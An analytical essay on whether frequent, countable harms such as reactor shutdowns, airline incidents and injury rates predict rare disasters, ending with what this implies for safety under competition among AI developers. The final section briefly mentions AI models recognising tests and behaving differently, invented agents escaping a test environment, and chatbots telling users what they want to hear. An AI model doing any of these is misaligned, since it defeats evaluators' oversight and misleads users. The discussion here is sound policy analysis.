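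## Whether frequent harms track the risk of rare disasters

Even when a study gets cause and effect right, its findings apply only to the harm it counts. There have been too few nuclear meltdowns to compare them under two kinds of owner, so researchers count emergency shutdowns instead. They count airline incidents for the same reason. In hospital studies, they use heart-attack deaths to represent the overall quality of care. Each of these is a proxy, a frequent event that researchers use in place of something they can't count. Anyone who infers the risk of disaster from a proxy assumes that both have the same causes, so that a firm with fewer small failures also has a lower risk of catastrophe.

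### When a proxy works

Suppose every disaster starts as a minor event that gets out of hand. If M is the number of minor events a year and e is the chance that one of them escalates, the expected number of disasters is D = M × e. Firms report only a share s of their minor events, so the official count is R = M × s. Combining the two gives

D = R × e ÷ s.

The researcher sees only R. If e and s stay the same, a 20 per cent fall in reported events means a 20 per cent fall in the risk of disaster. But competition may also change how well firms contain small failures or how many they report.

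Suppose a regulated utility sells a reactor to an owner that faces competition. After every emergency shutdown, backup pumps have to cool the fuel. If they fail, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdowns a year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that backup cooling fails | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of core damage in a year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

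The new owner has replaced worn turbine parts that caused shutdowns and lost sales, but has put off work on the diesel generators that run the backup pumps. The generators normally stand idle, so neglecting them doesn't reduce sales until there is an emergency. Shutdowns halve, but the risk of core damage doubles. Fifty such reactors would have a core-damage accident once in 400 years on average before being sold and once in 200 years afterwards, so the accident record would not reveal the change within a lifetime.

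Researchers can also make the opposite error, taking a rise in shutdowns as a sign of greater danger. If operators learn to stop the reactor at the first odd reading, shutdowns become more frequent but less dangerous.

### American reactors under new owners

After electricity reform, almost half of the 103 American reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent power companies (Davis and Wolfram 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected them to run the reactors better. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) uses difference-in-differences to test the effect on safety, with the reactors that utilities kept as the comparison group.

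She gave each quarter its own baseline and adjusted for differences between the plants, including their technology and size. The reactors were sold at different times, with the median sale in 2001, so she lined them up by date of sale. Her analysis covers four kinds of evidence, each with a weakness as a guide to the risk of core damage.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
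| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, chiefly emergency shutdowns | Whether the backup systems would have worked |
| Fires | The number of fires | How close a fire came to safety equipment |
| Escalated enforcement | Serious violations that the regulator pursued | Lapses that inspectors never found |
| Radiation exposure | The dose that employees received | Risks to people outside the plant |

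All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. On a London School of Economics blog, Hausman writes that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but that they hold up under several versions of the analysis. She writes cautiously that the competing plants' record was "if anything" better than the regulated plants'.

A rough calculation shows why the estimates are noisy. Rust and Rothwell reported 1.6 emergency shutdowns per plant in 1990, which would mean about 80 a year at 50 sold reactors. By the formula used earlier for airline accidents, detecting a fall of one-fifth with difference-in-differences takes about 700 events in each of the four groups, or nearly nine years of data before the sales and nine years after. Shutdowns were becoming rarer, so even more years were probably needed.

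The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram found that their operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, and Hausman puts the extra output at more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A reactor that runs for more hours has more opportunities to malfunction, so the extra hours could have hidden an improvement in safety but could not explain a fall in malfunctions. For example, if a reactor had 10 malfunctions in a year when it ran for 80 per cent of the hours, and 9 in a year when it ran for 90 per cent, malfunctions would have fallen by 10 per cent per reactor and by 20 per cent per hour of operation. Hausman's conclusion that higher output did not reduce safety therefore holds whether malfunctions are counted per reactor or per hour.

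The two results are less independent than they look, though, because an emergency shutdown takes a reactor out of service and so reduces its output. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of Davis and Wolfram's work, attributes the gain in efficiency mainly to fewer days out of service each year. But the gain of ten percentage points is equivalent to about 36 days a year, and much of that probably came from shorter planned stops for refuelling.

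Workers also do much of their inspection and repair during those stops, when they can reach parts that are inaccessible in a running reactor. A shorter stop may reflect better planning or fewer inspections. Either way, it lowers radiation exposure, because workers receive most of their dose during these stops. The fall in exposure is therefore good for workers but ambiguous evidence about the reactor's safety, as longer intervals between overhauls were for jet engines.

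### A challenge to the shutdown figures

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered mistakes in the data and method. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only the years before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer significant in any version of the analysis.

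This weakens the claim that competition improved safety. If new owners had managed their reactors better, the gain should have appeared in the first six or seven years after a typical sale. An effect that depends on two later years is more likely to come from chance or a separate event. Dropping years leaves fewer shutdowns to count, so the loss of significance alone would be weak evidence against the claim. But Lei and Tsai report that the estimate itself shrank after their corrections, which a smaller sample doesn't explain.

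Hausman (2019) replied to them in *Comment*, published in the same issue. Their criticism concerns shutdowns and does not address her figures on fires, enforcement and radiation exposure. Neither side found that the sold reactors got worse. The best-supported reading is that the sales did no visible harm and may have done some good.

### From shutdowns to core damage

Hausman acknowledges the most important gap, which is that the risk of a catastrophe is "not directly measurable". She relies instead on public data that are "presumed to be positively correlated with the risk of disaster". The presumption is reasonable because an emergency shutdown is often the first step towards core damage. But a count of shutdowns does not measure the second step, the failure of the backup systems.

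Counts of fires and emergency shutdowns can leave out serious dangers, as the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the regulator had recently allowed the owner to delay an inspection of the lid by several weeks. The hole was probably more dangerous than many ordinary turbine faults combined, but it had caused no fire or emergency shutdown.

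One such plant shows that a reactor can have a good record on shutdowns and fires while its risk of core damage rises. It isn't evidence that the sold reactors had hidden problems, or had more of them than the unsold ones.

### Incidents that nobody reports

A proxy also fails if the share of events that firms report changes over time or differs between firms. This is a serious problem with airline incidents. Their advantage is that they were 29 times as common as accidents at Rose's airlines, so an estimate of the same proportional effect would be more than five times as precise.

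Rose's findings on international flights are a reason for caution about that gain in precision. These flights were about 35 per cent more dangerous than domestic flights in her accident data, but they had only 1 to 5 per cent of the incidents expected on comparable domestic flights. It is hard to believe that flights with more accidents had so few incidents. Rose thinks the gap is at least partly due to reporting, because the FAA knows less about what happens outside American airspace and is less likely to notice when an incident goes unreported. She could not tell how much of the difference was real.

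Accidents are hard to conceal, but captains may disagree about whether a hazard counts as an incident. Suppose Alder Air has 50 incidents per million departures and reports 90 per cent of them, while Birch Air has 100 and reports 40 per cent. The official figures are 45 for Alder and 40 for Birch, so the more dangerous airline appears safer. Safety-conscious airlines may well report a larger share of their incidents, which would bias real comparisons in the same way.

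Changes in reporting technology can also affect the number of recorded incidents. In the mid-1980s, air traffic control centres adopted software that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together, and reported near-collisions increased whether or not flying had become more dangerous. Rose gave each year its own baseline to remove the effect of such changes. Incidents are also more often partly the fault of controllers than accidents are, so they are less informative about the airline.

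If airlines that are short of money report fewer of their incidents, they will look safer than they are. Rose found more reported incidents at small and medium-sized airlines with low profits, so if those airlines under-reported, the true link is stronger than her estimate. Under-reporting would also exaggerate a finding of fewer incidents under competition, because firms with more to lose from bad publicity would have more reason to keep quiet.

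Bizet (2017) found direct evidence that reporting can change without a change in safety. He studied significant safety events at French nuclear stations, whose operators declare the events themselves. Using a quasi-natural experiment, he found that closer monitoring by local bodies made managers comply better with the reporting rules but did not change how carefully they ran the stations. A closely watched station would therefore tend to declare more events than an equally safe one that was watched less closely. Reactor shutdowns are less vulnerable to this problem than most incidents, because a large power station's disconnection from the grid is hard to hide, while a small fire is easier to leave unreported.

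### Hospital measures that disagree

Hospitals have many kinds of frequent harm, so researchers can run a test on them that they can't run on reactors. If general good management determined how often all these harms occurred, a hospital that did well on one measure would usually do well on the rest. Gravelle, Santos and colleagues (2012), in *Hospital quality competition under fixed prices*, checked this on 16 measures of quality at 147 English hospital trusts. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With 147 trusts, a correlation closer to zero than 0.21 is not statistically significant by a strict test.

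| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All deaths and deaths from high-risk conditions | 0.80 |
| Deaths from high-risk conditions and deaths from stroke | 0.49 |
| Readmissions after hip and after knee replacement | 0.32 |
| Deaths after surgery and deaths after hip fracture | 0.20 |
| Deaths from stroke and readmissions after stroke | 0.04 |
| Readmissions and repeat operations after hip replacement | 0.01 |
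| Patients' trust in doctors and deaths from high-risk conditions | −0.15 |

The highest correlation arises partly because deaths from high-risk conditions make up much of all deaths. A hospital's death rate among stroke patients is almost unrelated to the share who return as emergencies, though the same wards treat them. The last correlation is weak but has the expected sign, since patients trust doctors slightly more where fewer die.

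Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Noise in two measures lowers the correlation observed between them. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.31. Repeat hip operations are a noisy measure because only about 1.1 per cent of patients need one within a year. At a hospital with 300 hip patients, luck alone would produce a typical deviation of 0.6 percentage points, which is as large as the whole spread that Gravelle and colleagues found across the trusts. This measure may therefore be too noisy to correlate with any other measure.

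American hospitals show a similar pattern with more common outcomes. *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures* (Mordoh, 2011) describes Rosenthal's work on deaths from heart attacks, strokes, pneumonia and other conditions. The correlations between conditions ranged from 0.30 to 0.34, so hospitals' records on one condition account for only about a tenth of the variation in their records on another. Rosenthal concluded that judging a hospital by a single diagnosis may not be valid.

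The choice of measure affects what a study finds about competition. Gravelle and colleagues compared hospitals with many and few rivals, and those with more rivals had lower death rates on some measures, higher readmission rates on some others and less satisfied patients. The results also changed with how the study treated London and local population. These comparisons were made at one date, so they don't show what competition caused. But a researcher who looked only at deaths might have reached the opposite view from one who looked only at readmissions.

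In another study that Mordoh summarises, Rogowski, Jain and Escarce found lower death rates in less concentrated American markets for three to five of the six conditions they examined. They found no significant effect on heart attack deaths, so anyone using those as the proxy would have missed the benefit.

If a hospital's stroke deaths are a poor guide to its stroke readmissions, a reactor's emergency shutdowns may also be a poor guide to its risk of core damage. The comparison has limits, because a hospital has many separate teams, whereas operators run a reactor from one control room.

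### The accident pyramid

The belief that small accidents predict large ones is much older than these studies. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, published a ratio based on thousands of industrial accident reports. For every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. In the 1960s Frank Bird analysed more than 1.7 million reports from nearly 300 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Safety managers draw these figures as a pyramid, with serious injuries at the top, and infer that reducing the minor incidents at the base will also reduce the serious ones.

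The strongest evidence that frequent harms track the risk of rare disasters comes from research that follows the same workplaces over time. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Studies of fatigue also suggest that small and large failures can share a cause. A shift of more than 24 hours more than doubles a doctor's risk of a car crash and raises the risk of a near miss more than fivefold. Counting near misses would therefore correctly show that long shifts make a crash more likely, but would overstate the increase.

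However, the ratio of minor to serious accidents varies widely. British figures from the mid-1990s show 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death, while research on work in confined spaces found hardly more minor accidents than serious ones. Heinrich's original records have never been found, so nobody can check his numbers. He also relied on reports by supervisors, who tended to blame the workers.

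The more basic objection is that the ratio of minor to serious accidents at one moment doesn't predict how serious accidents will change when a company reduces minor ones. Suppose a refinery has 300 minor injuries a year, of which 250 are slips, cuts and strains and 50 are burns from leaking chemicals. New handrails and better boots halve the slips, cuts and strains. Total injuries fall by 42 per cent, to 175, but the pipes leak as often as before and the refinery is as likely to explode. The pyramid works far better within one kind of hazard than across all of them. The mining result fits this, because rockfalls and vehicles can cause both minor injuries and deaths.

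### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that processed ingredients for petrol. They pumped too much liquid into a tower. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed fifteen people in and around nearby office trailers and injured about 180 others.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the refinery's injury rate the year before had been the lowest in its history. BP asked an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it had the risk of major accidents under control. It found that BP had paid much more attention to personal safety, which covers slips,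 falls and vehicle accidents, than to process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks.

The two investigations differed on the role of money. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting and pressure to keep production going. The Baker panel said it did not have enough information to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety. Neither measured the effect of competition, so Texas City is evidence about whether frequent harms track the risk of disaster, but only weak evidence about market pressure.

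Texas City is a single case, which investigators examined because the refinery exploded. To find out whether injury rates predict explosions, a researcher would also need the rates at refineries that did not explode. If most refineries had low injury rates in 2004, the low rate at Texas City is not evidence either way. The explosion does show that a low injury rate does not guarantee safety from major accidents, though BP had roughly been treating it as a guarantee.

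### Why competition may pull the two apart

Competition rewards a firm for what others can see and respond to, as when customers leave after a crash. Insurers can price frequent claims from their records, but for rare disasters they have little except the proxies that researchers use. A manager who runs a reactor for five years with a core-damage risk of 1 in 10,000 a year has a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing such an accident in that time, while every emergency shutdown shows up in that year's accounts.

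Suppose a competing owner sells electricity from a 1,000-megawatt reactor at $40 per megawatt-hour, so a three-day shutdown costs it about $2.9 million in lost sales. The owner can spend $1 million a year on either turbine maintenance or the backup generators. Spending it on maintenance would prevent one such shutdown every two years, while spending it on the generators would cut the yearly risk of core damage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that a disaster would do $100 billion of harm, of which the owner would bear $10 billion before going bankrupt.

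| Use of $1 million a year | Benefit to the owner | Benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine maintenance | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Backup generators | $0.5 million | $5 million |

The owner buys the turbine maintenance but not the generators, although the generators are worth more than three times as much to society. A regulated utility that can pass all its costs to customers has little financial reason to prefer either, and may buy both because its engineers ask for them. Researchers comparing the two owners would see fewer shutdowns at the competing plant and conclude that it was safer.

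The law can widen the gap between the last two columns. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined the incentives that the Price-Anderson Act created for American nuclear plants. The Act required plants to maintain cover of about $660 million and capped what they could owe to the public. Congress has since made that figure many times larger, but if the cap is below the cost of a disaster, other people still bear part of the harm.

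English hospitals in the 1990s provide the clearest evidence of such a shift. Propper and colleagues found shorter waiting times but more heart-attack deaths under competition, so a researcher who had used waiting times as a proxy for good care would have concluded that competition improved care.

A regulator can make it worthwhile for the reactor's owner to maintain the generators. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the neglected generators and would close the plant for 30 days if they did. The owner now expects to lose $2.9 million a year by neglecting them (10% × 30 × $960,000), so it spends the $1 million. The threat is effective because a competing owner loses so much when its plant is idle. Hausman says that the improvement she found depends heavily on a strong regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants, and may not hold if safety rules weaken. She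 also says that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs, because it has no future profits to protect.

A firm can improve one kind of safety without taking effort away from the other. If the new owners improved training, record-keeping and the way engineers report problems, shutdowns and backup failures would both fall. Much of the disagreement about proxies is about whether the two kinds of safety compete for the same budget or depend on the same habits. A badly run firm can improve both unless it is short of cash, in which case it has to choose between them.

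### The defence of proxies, and how to test one

Researchers have a fair reason to use proxies, because counting meltdowns would not settle the question even after centuries of reactor operation, and regulators can't wait that long. An imperfect proxy can still be useful, and researchers can check it against others. Mordoh found 19 studies of hospital competition that used heart-attack deaths, and only two of them relied on that measure alone.

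There is also some evidence that reactor events reflect more than luck. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had lower rates of reportable safety events, after many adjustments. These events have standard reporting criteria, so operators have less discretion over what to report than airline captains do. Longer reviews may not have caused the lower rates, but if the events were pure noise, they would not be related to decisions that regulators made before the reactor opened.

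A change in a proxy is weaker evidence when other explanations would also predict it. Suppose a sceptic thinks the new owners are equally likely to have improved their reactors generally or to have moved effort from hidden to visible safety. Shutdowns would fall nine times out of ten in the first case and seven times out of ten in the second. If shutdowns fall, the sceptic should raise their estimate of the chance of general improvement from 50 to 56 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.6). A rise in shutdowns would be more informative. Firms under competition have good reason to protect visible safety, so if even that gets worse, hidden safety has probably suffered too.

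A better test would measure hidden care directly. Suppose each of 50 sold reactors has two backup generators, tests them monthly, and finds that one test in 50 fails. That gives 1,200 tests and 24 failures a year. If the comparison group is the same size, difference-in-differences would detect a doubling of the failure rate with about two years of data both before and after the sale. Repair backlogs and the results of surprise inspections could also be used to measure hidden care. If shutdowns fell at the sold reactors and generator failures did not rise, the argument that effort shifted away from hidden care would be much weaker.

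Researchers could also weight events by how close they came to disaster. The American nuclear regulator already has a programme that estimates the chance that each serious event would have led to core damage. A hundred turbine faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, add up to a chance of 1 in 10,000. A single loss of outside power with one generator broken might have a chance of 1 in 1,000, ten times the total for the faults. A simple count would give the faults a hundred times the weight of the power failure.

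Refineries have moved in this direction since Texas City. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that asks companies to record leaks of dangerous substances by size, along with occasions when safety systems had to activate. These events can lead to an explosion, so they are a much more plausible proxy than sprained ankles. To validate them, someone would have to show that refineries with more small leaks later had more large ones, and that the ratio between the two stayed the same when a company came under pressure to cut costs. The second condition matters most for studies of competition, because a proxy that predicts disasters well across firms in ordinary times can still fail if the reform under study changes which failures firms bother to prevent.

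## What carries over to competition in advanced AI

Nobody has studied AI companies the way Rose studied airlines, so people who worry about an AI race borrow evidence from other industries. A prominent example is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research for policymakers on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. It acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, but cites theory and empirical studies for the claim that firms in highly competitive markets "tend to under-invest in safety measures" when fixed costs are high, each extra customer costs little to serve, and network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it. AI seems to fit, since GPT-4, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, cost an estimated $40 million to train and only a few cents per query to run.

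### What the cited studies found

Two of the four works cited for this claim are about labour and pollution standards, which governments set. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom in labor standards?*, tested whether countries weaken workers' rights when their closest export competitors do. They found no evidence of this in two samples covering most of the world's states over nearly three decades, so their study, if anything, counts against the claim.

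The other two works concern technology platforms. *Strategic Intellectual Property Sharing* (Niculescu, Wu and Xu, 2016) uses game theory to work out when a company should open its platform to a rival. It is a theoretical model of business strategy, not an empirical study of safety.

The 2025 report also gives the example of early commercial aviation, in which airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety to keep ticket prices competitive. Its source is the published version of Rose's survey. But Rose's accident data begin in 1955, and the government controlled fares until 1978, so for most of that period airlines had little scope to compete on ticket prices. In the working paper, Rose uses "cut corners" to describe what supporters of renewed regulation alleged, and then tests the allegation. Her results give it some support. She reports a link between low profits and accidents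 in general, and finds that an operating margin 5 percentage points higher went with more than 15 per cent fewer fatal accidents. The example leaves out her other main finding, that flying kept getting safer after deregulation.

The 2025 report concludes only that the evidence from elsewhere suggests "cause for concern". It adds that a company releasing risky models could lose users' trust, which might give it a stronger reason to invest in safety than competition gives it to skimp on it.

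The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". Its passage on competition no longer mentions airlines, and it cites mostly theoretical models of an AI race and conceptual papers. One of the few works with data is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), in which Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers on safe AI development into nine approaches. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. The count shows which kinds of safety research the companies made public, but not whether they did less as competition grew. A company that kept all its safety research private would seem to do none.

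### Two models that give different answers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. The industry's total resources are fixed. When more firms share them, each puts a larger fraction into speed, because a firm that slows down is more likely to lose the race to a rival. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

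In the model, firms in a large enough market race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose five equal firms are racing for a prize of $100 billion, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe costing every firm $300 billion, including any that stayed out. The winner's expected payoff is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −$20 billion,

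so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose $90 billion (0.3 × 300), because the other four carry on. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of the prize, which is worth $14 billion (0.2 × 0.7 × 100), so it expects to lose only $76 billion. It will stay unless its own participation raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 4 percentage points.

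In the model from University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, extra resources can also reduce the risk of catastrophe because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above a critical market size, extra resources increase the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make a small group of developers less safe. The model also implies that if one firm could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

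*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result about some firms. It considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An accident, such as wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, costs the agency money through penalties or a damaged reputation. Either the provider or the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The paper excludes catastrophic risks.

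Suppose two agencies sell similar products to 10 million consumers. Each unit costs an agency 40 cents plus 4 cents for accidents. If accident costs fall with the square root of the amount of safety data, quadrupling the data cuts them to 2 cents. With c₁ and c₂ as the two agencies' unit costs in dollars, and one choice of how similar their products are, Tsoy's equations imply that each consumer buys

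q₁ = (1.2 − 2c₁ + 0.8c₂) ÷ 3.36

units from the first agency, which earns q₁² dollars per consumer. If the extra data costs $40,000, the first agency's profit changes as follows.

| | Rival doesn't buy the data | Rival buys the data |
|---|---|---|
| Agency buys the data | +$9,000 | −$10,900 |
| Agency doesn't buy the data | 0 | −$18,800 |

Each agency does better by buying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy, and each ends up $10,900 worse off than if neither had. This is the same kind of trap as the AGI race, but here the trap makes the product safer. The provider has a weaker incentive, because it must decide on its safety training before it negotiates fees. If the training costs the provider $60,000 and is worth $100,000 to the agencies, but the provider can bargain for only $50,000 of that, it won't do the training.

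The models reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things about who bears the losses from an accident. Tsoy's agencies bear the losses from their own accidents and can win customers from a rival by having fewer. In the AGI race, a catastrophe hurts every firm whoever causes it, and safety takes resources away from speed. Tsoy's agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but this may still be less than the public would want.

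Neither model provides evidence of how companies behave, because its conclusions follow from its equations and assumptions. Both could describe the same company, since competition might reduce a chatbot's everyday errors, which customers notice, while increasing the risk of a disaster. Counting only the errors would then mislead researchers, as counting reactor shutdowns can.

### How AI markets differ from the industries economists have studied

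The models suggest that the effect of competition depends on features of the market. AI differs from airlines, hospitals and reactors in several of these features, and the differences don't all have the same effect.

Much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never chose to use it, such as those whose intimate images are made with AI without their consent. Companies have less reason to be careful when the victims aren't their customers, as the New York garages did when lenient tests harmed people other than the car owner. Courts could make developers pay, but the 2026 report explains that it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it or the user. A start-up, like the haulier with few assets, also can't lose more than it owns, and *When Does Regulation by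 Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the owners of AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market, despite high valuations.

When customers can easily leave, a company has reason to fix only what they notice and dislike, and they may like something that makes the product worse. The 2026 report describes a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. If users prefer warm chatbots, competition for users could make chatbots less reliable without the tests showing it. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave the opinion that competition is a major factor in chatbots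 telling users what they want to hear. Business customers may judge products better than individual users do. Rose makes a similar point about aircraft, since the airlines that buy them have far more expertise than passengers.

Airlines, insurers and regulators could also learn from decades of crashes. AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so a safety manager can't easily show that a precaution is worth its cost. This makes it harder to resist competitive pressure inside a company. Unlike airlines, developers can test a model many thousands of times without endangering passengers, but the 2026 report warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

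Airlines and reactor operators competed under minimum safety standards that inspectors enforced. For AI, the 2026 report finds no established way to check, before release, whether a developer has accepted a reasonable level of risk. AI capabilities also improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years, so a new rule may be out of date when it takes effect. The reassuring results from airlines and reactors therefore probably understate the harm competition would do to AI safety under weak rules.

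The most important difference may be whether companies compete for repeated sales or for one decisive prize. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model two months early, but with a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would halve its value. The expected loss is $500 million (5% × $10 billion), so the company waits. Now suppose the early release would also raise its chance of winning a $500 billion market by one percentage point. That is worth $5 billion, so the company releases the model. According to the 2025 report, AI may be a winner-takes-all market, in which companies have strong reasons to cut corners if doing so would put them in the lead. If several companies instead sell similar products for decades, they have good reason to protect their reputations, and the airline evidence is more relevant.

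AI failures can also affect many users at once, because many applications may rely on the same model. Aviation has a smaller version of this problem. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, the FAA grounded every DC-10 indefinitely. Rose reports that McDonnell Douglas, which made the plane, lost about 10 per cent of its stock-market value in the four days after the crash and another 10 per cent when the FAA acted. She thinks investors may have been reacting more to the regulator than to a loss of reputation. A regulator would find it harder to withdraw a faulty AI model that hospitals and banks depend on, and nobody can recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded.

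Shared models make each failure larger, but their effect on incentives is less clear. A provider with many customers has more to lose from a single fault. But if governments can't let it go out of business, it may expect a rescue and take more risks. The 2025 report describes this possibility and notes that the evidence is mixed. Reliance on shared models also complicates the case for consolidation in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, because having fewer developers might slow the race but leave more of the economy dependent on each one.

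### What AI companies' own record can show

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to safety evaluations that came only after companies had released the models, too late to prevent a dangerous release. It also notes that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, the only one it had dedicated to controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Both events would be expected if rivalry were eroding safety, but they could have other causes, such as internal disagreements. The staff of a disbanded team may also continue their work elsewhere.

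Competition could also weaken a company's safety standard without anyone changing its wording. According to the 2026 report, some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models. Suppose each of five developers accepts an increase of one unit over the riskiest model on the market. If they release models in turn and each adds the full unit, still following the rule, the fifth model will be five units riskier than the one they started from. A careless rival would speed this up, because the others would then measure their models against a more dangerous one.

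Pauses in training and shelved releases suggest that competition doesn't always override other concerns, since a company that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. But a pause can be evidence of caution, earlier carelessness or both. Suppose two invented developers, Larch and Rowan, face the same competition. Larch discovers that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, have broken out of a test environment, and it stops training for a month. Rowan monitors its agents less closely, notices nothing and carries on. Counting pauses would make Larch look more careful than Rowan and counting incidents would make it look more dangerous, but both counts depend on how closely each company monitors its agents.

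The month-long pause shows that a company can stop under competitive pressure, but not whether the pressure shortened the pause. Without rivals, Larch might have stopped for six months. The companies that pause may also be the ones with the largest lead, which would lose the least by pausing.

Company leaders' statements are also inconclusive. Some have warned of catastrophe and called for regulation while investing billions in AI. The University of Chicago article suggests that firms may want common rules because they would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. A company might equally want rules because smaller rivals would struggle to afford compliance.

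### Why the earlier problems return

Interpreting an incident count requires knowing how much a system is used, and use of AI changes very quickly. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch. During such growth, reports of harm could rise steeply even if the product became safer. Use inside the companies is harder to measure. The 2026 report notes that leading developers have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so some of the most serious incidents could involve systems whose use outsiders can't measure.

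Voluntary disclosure creates the same problem as airline incident reports. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, relied on public documents and says it probably underestimated what companies do. It also warns that a company may acknowledge a risk without taking effective steps against it. Public documents can therefore understate or overstate what a company does about risks, and a developer with more safety staff may simply publish more.

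Several jurisdictions have recently introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules for AI, which make the effect of competition on safety harder to measure. When reporting becomes compulsory, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if safety hasn't changed, as happened when air traffic control centres began to report near-collisions automatically. A researcher could easily mistake that rise for an effect of growing competition.

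Finally, there are very few leading developers. Suppose a new rival puts pressure on two of five companies, and those two then have the worst safety records. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so if competition had no effect, chance alone would produce this result one time in ten. Even this, the clearest possible result, would miss the usual 5 per cent standard for significance. Observing millions of conversations wouldn't help much, because they would still come from only five companies. In practice the new rival would probably put pressure on all five at once, so the study would have no comparison group.

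### Rivalry between states

Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and the 2026 report warns that they may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not adopting them. The study by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi is the most relevant of the works cited in 2025 because it concerns rivalry between states. It gives some reason to doubt that governments always weaken their standards to match a competitor's. But countries that compete for export markets can share the gains from trade, and a weaker labour law is fairly easy to see and reverse. A government that believed AI would give its rival a lasting military advantage would have much more to lose by waiting.

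Evidence from companies is a poor guide to a military AI race between governments because several of the forces that restrain companies are missing. A military project can keep its accidents secret, and it has no customers to scare away or insurer to raise its premiums. People it harms may be unable to sue, particularly if they live in another country. Citizens can't easily switch to a safer government, and a rival country's population has no say. Domestic regulators might enforce minimum safety standards on private developers, but no equivalent of the FAA has authority over two rival governments.

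States have a reason to be careful that companies lack, because a government has to deal with whatever happens to its own population, while a company may leave most of the harm from a disaster to the public. This would push states towards safety if officials understood the risk and expected to be in office when the disaster happened, but it would do little to protect people abroad.

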